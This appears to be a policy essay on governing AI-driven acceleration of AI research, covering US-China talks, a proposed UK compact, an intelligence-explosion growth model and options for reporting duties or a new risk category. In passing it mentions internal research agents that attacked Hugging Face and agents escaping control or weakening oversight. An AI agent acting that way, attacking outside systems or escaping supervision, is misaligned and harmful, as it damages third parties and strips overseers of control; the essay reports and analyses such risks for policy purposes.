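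Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

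Export controls make verification harder to negotiate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. A chip registry would require China to tell the US which chips it has while the US is trying to limit its supply. China might want looser controls in return, but Bessent has argued that American companies need to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

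Britain hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office has set out four aims for it:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

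Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI that improves itself without human direction was the main reason for urgency, but none of the four aims limits it. The aim of independent checks comes closest to verification, although checking a company's safety work is much easier to agree on than letting a rival government inspect its data centres. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

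Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a commentary from the think tank Chatham House, that the Compact will need both the US and China. The two countries might accept shared reporting before they accept inspections. MIRI also proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding the stricter parts of its treaty later. A useful early test would be whether both countries could agree to report the same figure, such as the share of compute that research agents use, and let each other check the calculation.

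## Whether automated AI research should be a separate risk category

Legislators who require figures on automated research also have to decide whether to list AI-driven acceleration as a catastrophic risk in itself, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, or to treat it as something that makes those risks larger or brings them closer. The choice matters most when a company's research speeds up and nothing goes wrong. The company would have a risk to assess and control under the first approach, but might have nothing to report under the second.

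Current laws take the second approach, while the largest developers list automated research in their own frameworks. Other lists also differ. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks into five classes by their impact, and acceleration is not one of them. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has agreed on three areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised a company for leaving out automated research without giving a reason.

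Amazon combines the two approaches by making automated AI research a separate category but defining it in terms of other harms. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes it as one of the company's three critical thresholds. A model crosses this threshold by fully automating the development of models that pose severe risks, such as by speeding up work on weapons or hacking.

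### The intelligence explosion argument

In a September 2026 paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues make the best-developed argument that acceleration is dangerous. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speedup in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

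The argument starts with the size of the potential AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher one day. That is enough to do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's. Better software would then enlarge the workforce, which would improve the software further.

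Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, the paper models this as:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is software quality, λ is how much extra research labour helps, β is how quickly ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. The ratio λ/β is r. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

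Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year today would take about five weeks.

Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain this is. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1. If λ were 0.9 instead of 1.40, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last and there would be no explosion. The historical data come from years when compute grew quickly, which probably inflates r, although most estimates exclude improvements made after pretraining, which could have the opposite effect. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a shortage of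 compute would prevent a software-driven explosion. Limited data, tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that last three months or more could also slow the process.

The feedback loop between AI capability and AI research does not yet appear strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents at about 9%, and rising. The 9% estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

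A government could face a large acceleration in AI progress even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. At 9/15 of the required strength, each gain would lead to a further gain about 60% as large. The loop would then multiply an initial improvement by about 2.5 (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on) before it faded.

### Why thresholds for particular harms could come too late

Suppose safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons take a year to build, and a company starts building them when its models are a year away from the dangerous level. If research then doubles in speed, the models reach that level after six months and the safeguards are six months late. If research speeds up tenfold, the safeguards are almost eleven months late. The company had a sensible threshold for bioweapons, but it had assumed a constant pace of research.

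For this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues argue for preparing in advance. They expect the problem to be worst where defence depends on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Even without a new legal category, the company in the example could avoid the delay by starting earlier whenever its research sped up. But it would have to measure how fast its research was moving, and a law that lists only harms does not require that.

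The legal lists, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems escaping control, also omit some possible consequences of an intelligence explosion. One company or government could overpower the institutions that normally restrain it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds problems such as races to claim resources in space and the moral status of digital minds, and argues that a century of technological progress in a few years would force societies to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Legislators cannot set a threshold for every such problem in advance, but they could set one for the speed of progress.

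Chan, Winter and colleagues do not ask for a new entry in a list of catastrophic risks. They propose duties for companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level of it. Companies would report three kinds of information:

- how likely an explosion is, including what holds research back
- whether one has begun, including how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms improve
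- how people oversee the work, including how the company decides to use research agents more widely

The first two concern acceleration itself, so a company would have to report them even if it had found no increase in any other risk. In practice, this reporting would achieve much of the purpose of a separate category.

### Objections to a separate category

Faster research does not harm anyone by itself. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the risks of AI arise from deployment, not development. It concludes that policymakers should focus on deployment and worry less about the speed of development, even if AI begins to improve itself.

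This argument is weaker for research agents, because using them inside a company is already a form of deployment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also accepts that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. It proposes making society more resilient, but resilience takes time to build, so the speed of development still matters. Laws do sometimes regulate a means rather than a harm. A driver can be fined for speeding without hitting anyone, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold.

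A better objection is that a separate category would overlap with existing ones. The Institute for Progress and Toner and colleagues both expect automated research to add to risk mainly by making other dangers arrive sooner and weakening oversight, and most of the resulting harms already have a category. If a poorly supervised agent escaped, a company might have to analyse the event twice, as loss of control and as acceleration, without learning anything new. The main exception is concentration of power, which legislators could add directly to the list of categories.

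A risk category for research acceleration would also cover beneficial work. Existing categories cover specific harmful uses, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and exclude beneficial ones, such as helping to design a vaccine. A research speedup cannot be divided this way because the same faster process may produce better medicine, safeguards and weapons.

The category also has no obvious boundary. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, Narayanan points out that an AI system that "built its successor" might only have tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which software has done for years. Or it might have replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but denies that it automatically leads to superintelligence or rapid economic change,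 because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials.

The feedback might also stay weak. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, predicts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that progress will be more linear than explosive. He gives three reasons: agents are good at improving a single score while leading researchers have to balance many, each extra agent adds less than the last, and people will still compete for compute. On the second point, he thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem. OpenAI has since done so with the Navier–Stokes problem, though a mathematical proof is easier to check than a research strategy. His other two reasons remain plausible.

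Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a rule needs more justification if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on accelerating research would act on predicted harm. It would also restrict people who are not directly responsible if the danger is that someone else misuses a weapon design, but not if the danger comes from the developer's own agents, for which the developer is responsible. A reporting duty passed by a legislature would need much less justification.

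### Three positions in between

The mildest option is to make acceleration a factor in every risk assessment. A company would have to state how fast its research was moving and re-estimate when its models might reach each dangerous capability. The EU's Code of Practice already moves toward this by naming automated research as a source of other risks. This option would solve the problem of late safeguards in the bioweapons example, but it would miss any danger not on the list of risks being assessed.

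Governments could get the figures directly by requiring developers to report them, without prohibiting anything. The Institute for Progress favours a narrower duty, the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, under which developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. A company that saw no such risk in its research speedup could leave the speedup out, so Congress would have to explicitly require companies to report it.

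The third option is a category that applies only above a measured speedup, such as a doubling of the pace of research. This exempts companies whose research is moving at a normal pace, but speed is a poor guide to whether research has begun to accelerate itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder. In this model, a company can double its pace by spending more without strengthening the feedback, and the feedback can pass the critical point at another company before its pace visibly changes.

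Measuring one company at a time could also miss a feedback loop that runs through several. For example, an improvement at any of three companies might lead to a further improvement 70% as large at the same company, and one 20% as large at each of the other two, through published work, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Within any one company, each improvement would be smaller than the last. Across all three, each would lead to further improvements totaling 70% + 20% + 20% = 110% of its size, so improvements would grow.

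A legal threshold based on the strength of feedback would avoid some of these problems, but governments don't have the data to set one. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers, which is one of the main quantities they need. They also warn that AI may improve quickly at narrow research tasks without getting much better at anything else, so even a self-sustaining feedback loop might pose little danger. These gaps are a good reason to require reports before creating a category with stricter duties. Waiting is also risky, because AI research could suddenly accelerate before the reports provide enough data to set a usable threshold.

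### A developer that speeds up without an incident

The table shows what each approach could require of a hypothetical large developer. Its research speedup rises from 1.3 to 2.2 in a year, mostly because of AI, but it finds no new dangerous capability in its tests and its agents cause no incident.

| Approach | What the developer must do | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is not listed | Assess weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as before | Ask about the speedup only where it affects one of those risks |
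| A factor in every assessment | Recalculate when its models could become dangerous, and start safeguards earlier | Reject an assessment that assumes the old pace |
| A reporting duty | Report the speedup, AI's share in it and how people oversee the work | Investigate, but not restrict the research |
| A category above a doubling | Show that its oversight is adequate once the speedup passes 2 | Require safeguards from that point |
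| A separate category at any speed | Assess and reduce the risk from acceleration from the start | Require safeguards or limits even if no other risk has grown |

The wording would matter as much as the choice of approach. If California added acceleration as a fourth item in its definition of catastrophic risk, the definition's minimums for casualties and damage would still apply. The developer in this example could say that its speedup threatened nothing on that scale, and it would still have nothing to report. To change that, legislators would have to define the new risk by the pace of research or the loss of oversight instead of by casualties. California's existing duties to publish a framework and send regular summaries could then apply to acceleration. Its whistleblower protections could too, so a covered employee could report a dangerous pace without having to show that it was likely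 to kill anyone.
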